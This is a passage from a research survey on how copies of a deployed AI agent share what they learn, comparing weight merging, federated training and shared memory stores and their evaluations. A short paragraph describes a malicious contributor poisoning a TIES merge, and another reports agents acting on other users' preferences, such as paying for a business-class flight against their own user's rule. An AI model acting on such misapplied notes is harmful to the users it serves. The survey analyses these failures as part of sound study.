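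In McClendon's analysis, the two copies agreed on the direction of change in only 52% of the weights that both had altered, about what chance would produce. Their task vectors as wholes were also nearly unrelated, with a cosine of 0.06 to 0.10 (1 would mean the same direction and −1 the opposite). Most of the sign conflicts were therefore coincidences, unlike the conflict between the two date formats, and the choice of merging method made little difference.

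Federated training, in which copies repeatedly combine their weights, gives more varied results. *An Empirical Study and Open Testbed for Federated Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) trained robot-control models at eight simulated sites with five tasks each. One model matched joint training, while two others fell 5.75 and 14.75 points short. When the researchers changed the test scenes, the gaps shrank, and the model that had matched joint training beat it by 4 points. The paper's explanation is that each site could memorise only the object positions in its own tasks, and averaging the weights cancelled whatever the eight copies did not share.

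In *Fed-SE*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained five language-model agents in five different environments, including a simulated shop, a maze and the word game Wordle. On fixed training data, federated averaging beat joint training. But the joint model never won at Wordle, while copies trained alone sometimes did, so averaging may have come out ahead because the joint run was weak. Their full method, in which the agents also learn from new attempts, did better still, but the joint model had no new attempts to learn from.

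| | Copies | Difference between their data | Result against joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| McClendon | 2, merged once | Easier and harder errands in the same apps | 14.3–15.5% of tasks against 16.1% |
| *An Empirical Study and Open Testbed for Federated Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language-Action Models* | 8, averaged in rounds | Five different robot tasks each | From no gap to 14.75 points lower |
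| Chen and colleagues, fixed data | 5, averaged over 20 rounds | Five unlike environments | Mean success of 45% against 39% |
| *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, 5-billion-weight model | 8, synchronised every 24 steps | Portions of one mix of text and images | Text score of 69.8 against 70.1 |

Results from other comparisons are also mixed. *MergeBench* (2025) found that merged language models did worse than jointly trained ones on the tasks they had been trained for. In *Expert Merging* (2025), a carefully calibrated merge beat joint training on average in two models that handle images and text. On this evidence, a developer who has permission to pool the data has little reason to merge, but one who doesn't can recover much of the benefit of joint training by merging, at least with a handful of copies.

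A fleet has far more than a handful. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, merged up to nine specialists in subjects such as algebra, biology and code, using models of 0.5 to 72 billion weights. For a model of size *N* and *k* merged copies, the expected loss followed

*L* = *L*_∞(*N*) + *A*(*N*)/(*k* + *b*),

where *L*_∞ is a floor that no number of copies gets below, *A* sets how much there is to gain by adding copies, and *b* is a small correction. If *b* is negligible, going from one copy to five removes 80% of the avoidable loss, and going on to nine removes only another 9%. The floor depends on the copies' average change. With equal weighting, something that one copy in 1,000 has learned enters the merged model at a thousandth of its original strength. Averaging is a good way to strengthen what many copies have discovered independently,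 and a poor way to pass on a rare discovery, which is often the kind most worth sharing.

### Forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting happens because each gradient is computed only from the examples in the current batch. If a model has learned to book freight and then trains only on invoices, training will change the weights it uses for freight in whatever way improves its performance on invoices, even if this makes it worse at booking freight. Joint training avoids this by continuing to include examples of both tasks.

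Merging can restore some of the abilities a model loses during further training. *Command A* (2025) describes how Cohere builds a commercial language model by merging separately trained specialists. Specialists trained on short texts tend to lose some of the original model's ability to handle long ones. Merging a specialist with the original recovers much of that ability. The merged model also keeps the specialist's new skill, even though an equal merge halves every weight change from the specialist's training.

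Repeating the process makes this much harder. If a developer merged with the original weights in this way after every round, a change from the first round would shrink to a sixteenth after four rounds, unless later training renewed it. If the developer doesn't merge with the original, losses of old skills can accumulate. Averaging the copies removes changes peculiar to one copy but keeps those they share. When none of the copies practises an old skill, they may all lose it in much the same way, and the average will preserve the loss.

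The usual protection against forgetting is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training. Chen and colleagues had each agent keep its past successes and train on them again in every round. When they removed the old examples, average success fell only from 66% to 64%, but success in the maze fell from 80% to 40%. A developer watching only the average could easily miss that loss. Replay requires each customer to keep its old sessions for as long as the skill matters.

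Training copies separately for too long can also make merging less effective. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) merged specialists trained for between a quarter of the ideal duration and five times the ideal duration. Simple averaging worked much worse when the specialists had trained for too long. Methods that discard part of each specialist's changes worked best when training continued well past the ideal point, so a developer would have to choose the merging method and training time together.

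### What a deployed fleet would break

All instances of one version start from the same weights, which is the most important condition for merging. But ordinary instances don't train. A customer would have to run a separate training job, probably on an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights added to the frozen model, as McClendon and Chen and colleagues did. If the customer starts from a March checkpoint and the developer releases another in June, the customer's task vector describes changes to weights that have since changed. Engineers can still add it to the June model if the architecture is the same, but they can't count on the same improvement. At Cursor's pace of several checkpoints a day, a task vector could be out of date before the customer finishes computing it.

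The tasks would also differ more than in most of these experiments. McClendon's two copies used the same apps, and the eight robot sites trained on tasks from one family of benchmarks. Customers of a general assistant do unrelated work under conflicting rules, and much of that work has no automatic test of success. Each customer would have to decide what counts as a good outcome before its copy could train.

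Merging methods generally assume that every contributor is honest, and McMahan and colleagues explicitly left corrupted updates out of their study. Suppose nine copies move a weight by +0.04 and a malicious one moves it by −0.4. The plain average is an almost harmless −0.004. If all the changes survive trimming, TIES compares a positive total of 0.36 with a negative total of 0.4, chooses the negative sign, and applies the full −0.4. A developer could limit the size of contributions, but can't check a task vector by reading it, as they could with a note in a shared store.

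The customer also has to trust the developer. McMahan and colleagues point out that the gradient of a simple model based on word counts reveals exactly which words a user typed. Sums of many gradients from a large network are harder to decode, but attacks on them are still possible. A wholesaler that shares only weight changes would therefore reveal less than if it shared its full sessions, but it might still reveal something about them.

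Cohere avoids most of these problems with Command A because its own teams train the specialist models, all from the same starting model and for skills chosen in advance.

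## How do instances share a written store, and how much does it help?

A written store avoids some of the hardest problems of merging weights, since it can hold conflicting rules and no customer has to run a training job. But a person or a program has to decide what to write down, and a later agent has to find the entry and judge whether it applies. In 2026 several research groups measured what agents gain from other users' entries. Where they compared a shared store with each agent's private memory, the gain was usually a few percentage points and depended heavily on what the agent had already learned on its own.

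### From a session to a shared entry

In most shared stores, software records a session, extracts a lesson from the record, checks the lesson, publishes it, and retrieves it when another agent needs it. *SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind for OpenClaw, a personal assistant program that users run on their own devices.

SkillClaw records the user's request, every tool call, every reply or error from the tools, and the final answer. The intermediate steps matter because most skill failures are procedural. In its final answer, a booking agent may report only that the booking failed, while the full record includes the rejected date. The system then groups all users' sessions by the skills they used. If a skill worked for one user and failed for another, comparing the two sessions can show when the skill fails. A language model reads each group and revises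 the skill, writes a new one, or makes no change. It is instructed to keep the steps that worked and change only those that failed. The model also searches a separate group of sessions that used no skill for procedures worth writing down.

At night the system runs the old and revised versions of a skill on relevant tasks from that day, in users' idle environments, and the model compares the results. If the revision did better, the system copies it to every agent. The next day each agent has a list of skills in its context and loads those that seem to fit its task.

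Other systems differ in whose experience they accept and how they check it. *CoMIC* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter threshold to weaker agents. A language model in the cloud reviews each uploaded session and rates its confidence in the lesson from 0 to 1. The system subtracts 0.1 if the review needed a second try and another 0.1 if the session was very short. To enter the store, a lesson needs a score of 0.60 if it comes from a strong agent and 0.75 if it comes from a weak one. A lesson rated 0.8 that incurs both penalties scores 0.6, so it is accepted only from a strong agent. Because the reviewing model rates its own confidence, an overconfident reviewer would let bad lessons through.

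Liao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MemCo*, count evidence instead. Each of their agents keeps the details of its own surroundings and offers only general procedures to the others. The location of a kettle, for instance, stays private, while the rule to fill it before heating it can go into the shared store. The system adds up the episodes that support a procedure and those that contradict it, across all agents. A raw success rate would favour procedures that happened to work once, so MemCo uses a more cautious estimate called the Wilson lower bound. For a procedure with *s* episodes, of which a fraction ρ support it, the estimate is

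*W* = [ *s*ρ + *z*²/2 − *z*√(*s*ρ(1 − ρ) + *z*²/4) ] / (*s* + *z*²),

where *z* is about 1.645. A procedure enters the shared store if *W* is at least 0.35. One success in one episode gives only 0.27, but two in two give 0.43. Three successes in five also fall short at 0.27, while six in ten just pass at 0.352, because the same success rate counts for more when it rests on more episodes.

GitHub has Copilot check facts when it uses them because it expected a separate service for removing duplicates and settling conflicts in advance to be complex and expensive. Each fact cites the lines of code that support it. For example, an agent may note that a version number has to match in three files and cite all three places. Before using the note, a later agent reads those lines. If they contradict the note, its instructions encourage it to save a corrected version. If they support the note, its instructions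 encourage it to save the note again with a fresh date. This suits programming, where the evidence is in the repository. A booking agent with a note about a carrier's date format may have no way to check it except by trying to book.

### Six simulated days of SkillClaw

Ma and colleagues tested SkillClaw with eight simulated users over six days. The users gave their agents tasks during the day, and the system revised and tested its skills at night. The tasks came from *WildClawBench* (Ding, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with six categories and 60 long tasks, such as scheduling meetings by email or turning a football match into a report with video clips. The same model, Qwen3-Max, did the tasks, wrote the revisions and judged them. Ma and colleagues report results for four of the six categories.

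| Category | Tasks in the benchmark | Day 1 | Day 6 | When the score rose | Rise, in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social interaction | 6 | 54.01% | 60.34% | Day 2 | 0.4 |
| Search and retrieval | 11 | 22.73% | 34.55% | Day 2 (to 30.00%) and day 4 | 1.3 |
| Creative synthesis | 11 | 11.57% | 21.80% | Day 2 | 1.1 |
| Safety and alignment | 10 | 24.00% | 32.00% | Day 5 | 0.8 |

The last column shows how many extra tasks with full marks would produce each rise, assuming that every task in a category counts equally. For example, the 88% relative improvement in creative work amounts to about one extra task out of eleven.

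Most of the skills that passed the nightly test are routine checks and procedures. In search, the agent learned to confirm that a file exists before trying to open it. In creative work, it learned to check that its working folder contained the right inputs. The social skill turned a loose description of how to summarise workplace messages into a strict order of steps, and the safety skills covered what to do when a login to a code repository fails. Like the lesson about the wholesaler's date format, these skills prevent avoidable failures without making the model cleverer.

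A smaller test of three requests is consistent with this. After one round of revision, the score for saving a report rose from 28.3% to 100%, because the agent had lacked only details such as where to put the file and what format to use. The score for working out deadlines, which takes more judgment, rose from 41.1% to 48.0%.

The main trial gives little idea of how well the lessons would carry over to new work, because the users' daily tasks came from the same benchmark that produced the scores, and an agent should improve at a task it has practised. The one accepted social skill is labelled "03_task6", which matches the number of a single task in that category.

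### Can a tested store get worse?

Ma and colleagues state that "the deployed skill pool does not degrade over time" because SkillClaw publishes only revisions that beat the current version. This would follow if the nightly test could reliably distinguish better skills from worse ones, but their log gives reason to doubt that it can.

On the third night the system had no new search skill to test, so it retested the existing ones. It got a higher score and marked the result "Accept", and the reported search score rose from 30.00% to 34.55% on day 4. The same thing happened in the safety category on the fourth night, and the reported safety score then rose from 24% to 32%. The system had accepted safety revisions on each of the three previous nights, but the score had stayed at 24%. The whole safety gain and over a third of the search gain therefore came after nights when no skill changed.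 Both of these increases may be measurement noise.

When Ding and colleagues ran four other models on WildClawBench three times each, the standard deviation between runs was 0.9 to 4.9 points in search, so a rise of 4.55 points could easily be chance. In safety it was 0.6 to 2.3 points, which makes a chance rise of 8 points less likely. But none of the four models was Qwen3-Max. Also, in one detailed run with Claude Opus 4.6, each of the ten safety tasks scored either 0 or 100, so a different outcome on one task would have moved the category score by 10 points.

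SkillClaw's reporting method carries the best result forward, which makes noise look like progress and hides any decline. Testing an unchanged system twice and keeping the higher score overstates its performance by 0.56 standard deviations on average. With six tests, the average excess is 1.27 standard deviations. The largest standard deviation that Ding and colleagues found in search was 4.9 points, at which these excesses would be 2.8 and 6.2 points.

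Noise in test scores can also lead the system to accept a harmful revision. Suppose a revision lowers the true score by 2 points, and each test run has a standard deviation of 3 points. If the system runs the old and new versions once each, the worse one will score higher about 32% of the time. After five such revisions, the chance that the system has accepted at least one is about 85%.

Even a perfectly accurate test would cover only the tasks the system chose for that skill, and a skill can interfere with others. Ding and colleagues gave four models the three most downloaded skills for each category from a public library. Overall scores changed by between −0.1 and +5.2 points, but scores in some categories changed much more. GPT-5.4's score rose from 47.8% to 70.2% on coding and fell from 87.6% to 39.1% on social tasks, and all four models scored lower on safety. A store can also get worse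 when nobody edits it, as the wholesaler's would when the carrier changed its date format.

The nightly test is still worth having, because 13 of 19 proposals failed it and would otherwise have gone to every user. To support the stronger claim, Ma and colleagues would need to run each comparison several times, keep a separate set of tasks for measuring the whole store, and retest old skills as well as new ones.

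### Private experience against shared experience

SkillClaw's trial had no condition in which each user's agent kept its own skills, so it can't separate the benefit of sharing from the benefit of remembering. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes that comparison. Its system, ShareMem, keeps two kinds of notes for each user: preferences, such as how someone likes their tea, and experiences, which are procedures for a type of task. Only experiences go into the shared store, and the model that writes them is instructed to replace personal details with blanks. For example, a shared procedure for ordering a drink might include a step to look up the user's temperature preference, which the agent then searches for in its own user's notes.

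Hu and colleagues used three benchmarks and four models. In Mind2Web, agents predict each step of a task on recorded web pages, here on behalf of 20 simulated users. VitaBench 2.0 has 56 users with requests about deliveries, shops and travel. MemoryCode asks for code that follows rules a user laid down in earlier sessions. With the model Qwen 3.6-27B, the five memory conditions gave these results:

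| Condition | What the agent can read | Mind2Web: steps correct | VitaBench 2.0: tasks completed | MemoryCode: score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No long-term memory | 36.90% | 6.96% | 2.58 |
| Pref | Its own user's preferences | – | 26.93% | 59.84 |
| Local | Its own user's preferences and experiences | 43.06% | 26.93% | 66.41 |
| Share-all | Everyone's preferences and experiences | – | 25.90% | 67.38 |
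| ShareMem | Everyone's experiences, but only its own user's preferences | 47.16% | 29.10% | 69.32 |

Mind2Web involves no personal preferences, so two of the conditions don't apply to it.

The comparison between Local and ShareMem isolates the effect of other users' experience. ShareMem scored higher than Local with all four models on all three benchmarks, gaining 2.35 to 4.10 points on Mind2Web, 1.25 to 2.46 on VitaBench and 0.16 to 2.91 on MemoryCode. Some of these gains are too small to mean much on their own, but all twelve would be unlikely to favour ShareMem by chance. An instance's knowledge of its own user helped far more. On VitaBench, access to the user's preferences raised Qwen's success rate by 20 points, while other users' experience added about 2.

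In MemoryCode, experiences seem to have worked partly as reminders of what to look up. Private and shared experiences together raised Qwen's score by 9.48 points when the agent could search its user's preferences during the task, but by 1.37 points when it got only one batch of preferences at the start.

### When an agent's own experience is enough

The main Mind2Web test suited sharing unusually well. Hu and colleagues gave all the example tasks for a website to one user and the test tasks for that site to another, so no agent had its own experience of the site it was tested on. When they redistributed the same tasks so that agents had their own experience of the site for 49.6% of test tasks, Qwen's gain from sharing fell from 4.10 points to 1.30. When they raised that share to 98.8%, sharing lowered the score by 0.13 points, which is practically no difference.

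Other users' notes thus helped when they supplied missing information. At the wholesaler, a clerk who books with the same carrier every day would gain little from colleagues' notes about it, but a new clerk could gain a good deal, as could an experienced one who had to switch to an unfamiliar carrier.

The quality of the experience matters as much as its coverage. The Mind2Web notes came from human demonstrations of how to do each task, which a deployed fleet would rarely have. Hu and colleagues replaced all 1,009 demonstrations with agents' own attempts, including their mistakes. The score fell from 46.60% to 40.70% with shared memory and from 41.92% to 40.39% with private memory, so the advantage of sharing shrank from 4.68 points to 0.31.

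Hu and colleagues warn against concluding that private memory handles unreliable evidence better. In this test, an agent's private notes all concerned other websites, while the shared notes usually concerned the site it was using. Unreliable evidence could therefore reduce the benefit of the shared notes more, because they were more directly relevant to the task. Still, shared notes from unsorted attempts were hardly better than private ones, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to pool ordinary sessions without sorting them.

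Filtering stored sessions by quality helps, and agents that share a store can filter more strictly than agents with private memory. In a further test by Hu and colleagues, agents started with empty stores and added a session only if a high enough proportion of its steps were correct. Raising that threshold from 50% to 90% cut the number of sessions admitted from 184 to 27 with private memory and from 192 to 43 with sharing. The scores of agents with private memory fell from 37.25% to 36.22%, because most of them had few sessions left to draw on. The scores of agents that shared rose from 37.92% to 38.97%, because the remaining sessions covered 23 websites and every agent could use them.

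But that is only about two points above Qwen's score with no memory in the main test. The sorting also relied on the benchmark's answer key. A real fleet would have to estimate success from tests, user reactions or another model's judgment, and would face the difficulties that Cursor and Meta had when they turned such signals into rewards.

### Experience from a different system

A store of text can also serve agents built on different models or software. *EpiCon* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) tested this on eleven benchmarks of questions about documents, charts, diagrams and maps, using two harnesses, OpenAI's Codex and DeepSeek's, that both ran the same Qwen model. One harness built a store from 1,000 practice questions, and the other then used it and added lessons from 1,000 different questions. When the first harness used the enlarged store, its average score rose by 2.1 points if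 it was Codex (from 53.5 to 55.7, with the gain calculated before rounding) and by 3.2 points if it was DeepSeek's (from 53.4 to 56.6).

These gains may come as much from the amount of experience as from its source, because the store had received lessons from twice as many questions. To separate the two effects, Zeng and colleagues would have needed to run the first harness on the second thousand questions as well.

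The results by benchmark suggest that the contributor's skill matters. Codex was the stronger harness at extracting document contents. After Codex added to the other harness's store, that harness's score on this task rose from 52.3 to 65.9. After the weaker harness added to Codex's store, Codex's score fell from 63.4 to 58.9. CoMIC's stricter threshold for weak agents is meant to prevent this kind of loss.

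A new agent can also start from a store that other agents built. With a store built by Qwen in the Codex harness, a different model in the same harness scored 3.2 points higher on average than it did without memory, and Qwen in another harness scored 4.2 points higher. This shows that the lessons transferred to other models and harnesses, although an agent might have gained as much from a store of its own.

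MemCo gives a larger estimate of what sharing adds to private memory. Liao and colleagues had four agents gather experience in separate parts of ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and then tested them in rooms with new layouts. The agents completed 89.64% of the tasks with private memory alone, 97.14% with only the shared store, and 97.86% with both. Each agent also had to do chores from the parts of ALFWorld where the others had practised, so its private notes were often irrelevant, much as in Hu and colleagues' main test. The comparison used only one set of stored experience, so nobody knows how much the 8-point gap would vary if the agents gathered experience again.

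Household chores suit this method because the same few procedures, such as cleaning an object before putting it away, work in any kitchen. On a set of planning puzzles, GPT-4o-mini solved fewer with MemCo (55.56%) than with no long-term memory (57.78%).

### Short, edited stores

It might seem that a store should keep everything and leave the choice to the agent, but the experiments favour frequent editing. ShareMem's writing model can add, replace or remove entries. It first updates the user's private notes, and only accepted changes go on to the shared store, where the model again decides what to change. Hu and colleagues compared this with a version that could only add. On MemoryCode, over three groups of 20 users, the two methods gave these results with Qwen:

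| Group | Entries, editable store | Score | Entries, append-only store | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 69.34 | 462 | 62.74 |
| B | 17 | 66.94 | 467 | 65.70 |
| C | 1 | 71.67 | 493 | 68.60 |

The agents could read only five entries at a time, and in the append-only stores several of those could be near-copies. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the append-only version also wrote each entry without seeing what the store already contained. The most striking result is that a single entry for group C did better than 493. A single entry can't hold many specific lessons, so the benefit probably came from a general habit, such as looking up the user's coding rules before writing anything.

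Writing to the shared store directly from raw sessions used 7.43 million tokens in total, while editing privately before sharing used 3.76 million. Direct writing also led to lower scores in all three groups.

Organising or filtering the store improved results in both EpiCon and MemCo. In EpiCon, Zeng and colleagues compared a plain list of lessons with a tree that groups related lessons and summarises them. The tree scored higher on all four benchmarks. On the document benchmark, the tree scored 67.3 and the plain list 52.2, which was below the 57.1 the same agent scored with no memory. In MemCo, the Wilson rule admitted 426 procedures where a raw success rate would have admitted 736, and the smaller store gave slightly better results.

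Which entries an agent uses, and how many, can matter even more than the size of the store. MemCo normally drops entries that conflict with the current situation. When Liao and colleagues instead inserted five private and five shared entries at every step, success in the new layouts fell by 16 points to about 82%, which is worse than with private memory alone. Hu and colleagues found that the benefit on Mind2Web levelled off at about five entries.

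### Other people's preferences

A note that is accurate for one user can be wrong for another. Hu and colleagues studied this problem with the Share-all condition, in which agents could read other users' preferences. The system labelled those preferences with their source, reserved seven of the ten places in each search result for the agent's own user, and told the agent to treat other users' preferences as weak hints. On VitaBench, it also told the agent not to copy other users' exact preferences into an order.

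Agents sometimes copied other users' preferences. One ordered a hot milk tea for a user whose notes asked for extra ice, and attributed the choice to that user's earlier preference. Another booked and paid for a business-class flight to Seoul because it followed someone else's preference, although its own user required economy. In MemoryCode, an agent added another programmer's naming suffix to a function, which broke its own user's rule.

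Hu and colleagues checked the tasks that agents had failed after seeing other users' preferences. They confirmed this kind of misuse in 235 of 6,809 failures on VitaBench and 166 of 4,904 on MemoryCode, about 3.4% each. On MemoryCode the rate ranged from 0.3% for DeepSeek's model to 10.7% for Gemma. The same language model flagged and confirmed the cases, and it may have missed some, so the true rates could be higher.

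Without the reserved places, the search ranked everyone's preferences only by similarity to the request. Fewer than two of the ten results then came from the agent's own user, and scores fell. The more users a store has, the more likely another user's note is to match the wording of a request better than anything the agent's own user has written. Labels didn't reliably solve this, so ShareMem's design, in which an agent cannot retrieve other people's preferences at all, is safer. Copilot follows the same principle by treating personal preferences separately.

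### The size of the gain

GitHub has the best evidence from real work. In a randomised comparison of its Copilot coding agent with and without memory, developers merged 90% of the agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83% when it didn't. For the code review agent, the share of positive feedback rose from 75% to 77%. GitHub reports that chance would produce either difference less than once in 100,000 times. However, the baseline was no memory at all, and a repository's store includes what Copilot learned from the same developer's earlier sessions, so some of the 7-point gain in merges would probably remain if each developer had only a private store.

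In the tests that compared shared memory with private memory, sharing added 0.2 to 4 points in ShareMem and about 8 in MemCo. The larger gains came when agents worked on sites or chores that were new to them and the store held expert demonstrations or well-supported procedures. The gain was close to zero when agents already had relevant experience or when the shared notes came from unsorted attempts. A fleet's instances are therefore most likely to benefit from one another when they start on something unfamiliar that others have already done well. None of these tests pooled the experience of more than 56 users, so they don't show whether the gain would keep growing with thousands.

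## What happens when deployments teach conflicting lessons?

When an agent retrieves two contradictory rules from a shared store, it has to act on one, and the right choice depends on why the rules conflict. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi et al., 2025) sorts disagreements among web pages by cause, and the same causes apply to lessons from deployed instances.

### Four kinds of conflict

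| Why the lessons conflict | Example at the wholesaler | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| One is false | A booking fails during an outage, and the agent notes that the carrier refuses Monday pickups. Other agents book Mondays without trouble. | Remove the false lesson |
| Both are true in different settings | One carrier wants the year first in dates, and another wants the day first. | Keep both, each with its carrier's name |
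| One has gone out of date | A carrier wanted the year first until the summer and has wanted the day first since. | Use the new rule and retire the old one |
| Users want different things | One manager wants the cheapest carrier, and another wants the fastest. | Follow the manager who is asking |

A fix for one kind of conflict can cause errors when applied to another. If the wholesaler's store always preferred the newest rule, agents would switch date formats whenever a colleague booked with the other carrier. If it followed the majority, it might delete the correct format for a carrier that few people use. If it kept every rule, agents would go on using the format that the carrier dropped in the summer.

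More evidence can settle the first three conflicts in the table, but it can't settle differences in what users want. Cattan and colleagues recommend that a search assistant summarise opposing opinions neutrally, but a booking agent can't stay neutral because it has to pick a carrier. The ShareMem tests suggested that preferences are safest where only their owner's agents can read them.

### Recognising a conflict

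Cattan and colleagues collected 458 search queries, with about nine results each, and had experts label the kind of conflict among the results. When they told a model the correct label, the share of answers that handled the disagreement appropriately rose by about 24 percentage points. Without the label, models often misidentify the kind of conflict. Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, tested newer models on 406 of the queries, and the best one classified 70.0% correctly. All of them did badly at identifying false sources, although only four of the test queries included one. Publication dates had no measurable effect on the specialised classifiers in the study, even though a date is often the best clue that a page is old.

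In a fleet, the two sides of a conflict may also never appear in the same context. *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (Zhao, 2026) planted contradictory facts in document-review tasks and compared a single agent with a lead agent that had to delegate to workers. Delegation raised the share of conflicts for which the system retrieved both claims from 50.2% to 68.7%, but the share it detected fell from 16.2% to 13.2%. Assuming a system can detect a conflict only after retrieving both claims, the single agent caught about 32% of the conflicts it could have caught, and the delegating system caught 19%. Workers passed both claims back to the lead agent for only 35.2% of the pairs they had found. Detection was better than the single agent's when one worker read both claims, and worse when different workers read them.

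Instances that serve different users resemble those separate workers, so something has to compare their lessons. According to *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (Bronsdon, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both released background processes this year that review and rewrite an agent's memories between sessions. Such a process can find contradictions, but rewriting can remove the evidence needed to resolve them.

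In *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*, Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues (2026) found that models often turn a statement such as "I am working at Corvida" into the note "The user works at Corvida", losing the suggestion that the job may be temporary. Three models did this in 210 of 381 matched pairs and never made the opposite change. One model that later read the notes acted without checking with the user on 64% of the "works" notes and 40% of the "is working" notes. Most other reader models showed little or no difference, and one showed the reverse. Panthi and colleagues recommend keeping the user's original wording alongside the note, a small addition that would also help with other kinds of conflict.

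### Recording where a lesson came from and where it holds

Two lessons that are true in different settings stop conflicting once each is recorded with its scope, the conditions under which it holds. But an agent usually writes a lesson after seeing only one setting, so it has to guess the scope. *FederatedSkill* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes scopes that are too broad as well as ones that are too narrow.

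The system has three clients, each an agent with its own skill library. A client uploads proposed changes to its library but keeps its full sessions private. An agent on a central server reads the changes, keeps a table of which kinds of task each client can do, and updates each library separately. In one family of tasks, clients planned factory capacity from a starting figure that combined overdue work with the first week's demand. A client running the Qwen model wrote a rule to subtract the demand for week 4, because that was the first week in its task. After seeing a different plan, it changed "week 4" to "the first period". The server had passed the rule to a client running Kimi, which later used it to solve a task whose starting figure was for week 3. A Kimi agent that had learned alone counted the demand twice and failed.

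In the other example, a client wrote a table of field names for reports on changes to shops, departments, assets and schools. The server gave the table to the Kimi client, which then had to report changes to data-centre hardware. The table had no row for hardware, so the client used generic names such as "removed_ids" and failed the test, which required "decommissioned_servers". The Qwen client, which had never received the table, read the field names in the task and succeeded. Yang and colleagues suggest that the server check whether such a table covers the next task before supplying it.

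Recording each note's source helps operators judge whether notes that agree are independent evidence. If ten notes say that a carrier refuses Monday pickups, but all ten come from the morning of the outage, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. An operator who knows where a false lesson came from can also look for others from the same session.

### How far to trust the fleet's average

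Often nobody knows whether a difference between deployments is real. Suppose a procedure has worked in 80% of one deployment's 25 trials, while the fleet's average is 60%. The deployment may suit the procedure unusually well, or it may have been lucky. Partial pooling is the usual statistical answer. It takes a weighted average of the two figures:

estimate = *w* · (local average) + (1 − *w*) · (fleet average), with *w* = *t*² / (*t*² + *s*²/*n*).

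Here *n* is the number of local trials, *s*² is the variance of a single trial, and *t*² is the variance in true success rates across deployments. The ratio *s*²/*n* measures how much luck is likely to have affected the local average. The more the true success rates differ, the more weight the local result gets.

Suppose *t* is 0.1, so true success rates typically differ from the average by about 10 points, and *s*² is 0.25, the highest possible value for a trial that either succeeds or fails. With 25 local trials, *t*² and *s*²/*n* are both 0.01, so *w* is 0.5 and the estimate is 70%. With only 5 trials, *w* would be 0.17 and the estimate 63%. With 100 trials, *w* would be 0.8 and the estimate 76%. If the deployments differed much more, with *t* at 0.3, 25 trials would give a *w* of 0.9 and an estimate of 78%.

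The formula estimates how well a lesson works, but it can't combine the lessons themselves. Two date formats, for example, have no useful midpoint. It also assumes the fleet's average is a sensible starting point. If a procedure always works with half the carriers and never with the other half, the average of 50% describes none of them. User preferences vary so much that *w* is close to 1 for anyone with a history, so the fleet's average is useful mainly as a default for new users.

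*P-FedSkill* (Lin, Ji and Ji, 2026) uses a version of partial pooling to choose skills for each client. It counts the other clients' average as 8 local trials, so *w* is *n*/(*n* + 8). In the example above, that gives an estimate of 75%, and subtracting one standard deviation as a penalty for uncertainty lowers it to 68%. A client with no trials of its own would get 60% minus 16 points, or 44%.

Each skill in P-FedSkill also has a written condition for when it applies. The system compares this condition with descriptions of all the client's tasks and of the tasks the client failed, then adds both similarity scores to the success estimate. All three numbers can be as high as 1, so a skill that sounds relevant can outrank one that has worked better. The system then picks a few of the skills it has chosen for a client to use on each new task.

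### One library or many

*FedSkillGit* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead gives all clients one common skill document and manages it much as programmers manage shared code. In the main experiment, three of the ten clients take part in each round, working through their own tasks and proposing edits to particular rules. After a privacy filter, the server merges the edits into a candidate version, which all ten clients test on tasks they have set aside. The server publishes the candidate only if its combined score is at least as high as the current version's. A separate record of ineffective edits discourages clients from proposing them again.

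Lan and colleagues tested three models on three sets of questions. In all nine combinations, the common document beat clients that learned alone, by 4.3 points on average. It typically scored 0.8 points below a document that a single process had developed from pooled data.

The server relies mainly on the test before publication to settle conflicts. The merging agent is instructed to drop only duplicate or malformed edits, so two contradictory edits can both end up in the candidate. The test uses the average score across clients, which can hide harm to a minority of them. If a candidate raised nine clients' scores by 2 points and lowered the tenth's by 10, the average would rise by 0.8 and the server would publish it. When a candidate fails, the server discards its good edits along with the bad ones.

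Yang and colleagues give each client a personalised library of lessons instead of one document shared by all. When three clients each ran a different model in a different harness, these libraries raised success rates by an average of 4.82 percentage points over learning alone. That corresponds to 5, 10 and 9 more completed tasks out of 166 per client. Results got worse in 8 of the 60 combinations of client and task family, each time by a single task. The average gain was about 8.4 points when all three clients used the same model and harness, so differences between the clients made their lessons less useful to one another.

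They also compared their method with a version that gave every client the same skill. This test covered five task families, with different models in one harness. Converted from percentages, the numbers of tasks completed out of 41 were:

| Client's model | Learning alone | One common skill | Personalised library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 20 | 20 | 24 |
| GLM-5 | 20 | 23 | 27 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16 | 18 | 23 |

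Personalising helped every client, and even the common skill was no worse than learning alone. The choice of task families probably overstates the benefit of personalising, because these five contain a quarter of the benchmark's tasks but accounted for 18 of the 29 extra successes that personalised sharing produced in that setting.

Lin and colleagues compared all three systems on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Five clients used the same model. In one condition each client got a similar mix of tasks, and in the other the mixes differed sharply. The results correspond to these numbers of completed tasks out of 83:

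| Method | Similar clients | Different clients |
|---|---|---|
| No skills | 50 | 50 |
| FedSkillGit | 50 | 53 |
| FederatedSkill | 54 | 56 |
| P-FedSkill | 62 | 63 |

On the 15 airline tasks with similar clients, FedSkillGit and FederatedSkill each completed 7, and the model without skills completed 8. A difference of one task could easily be chance, but sharing gave no reliable benefit there.

P-FedSkill's lead over FedSkillGit shrank slightly, from 12 tasks to 10, when the clients differed from one another. If P-FedSkill did better mainly because it is tailored to each client, its lead should have grown. A likelier explanation is that it also chooses skills for each task, which would help even if the clients were alike. Lin and colleagues report no test that separates these two effects.

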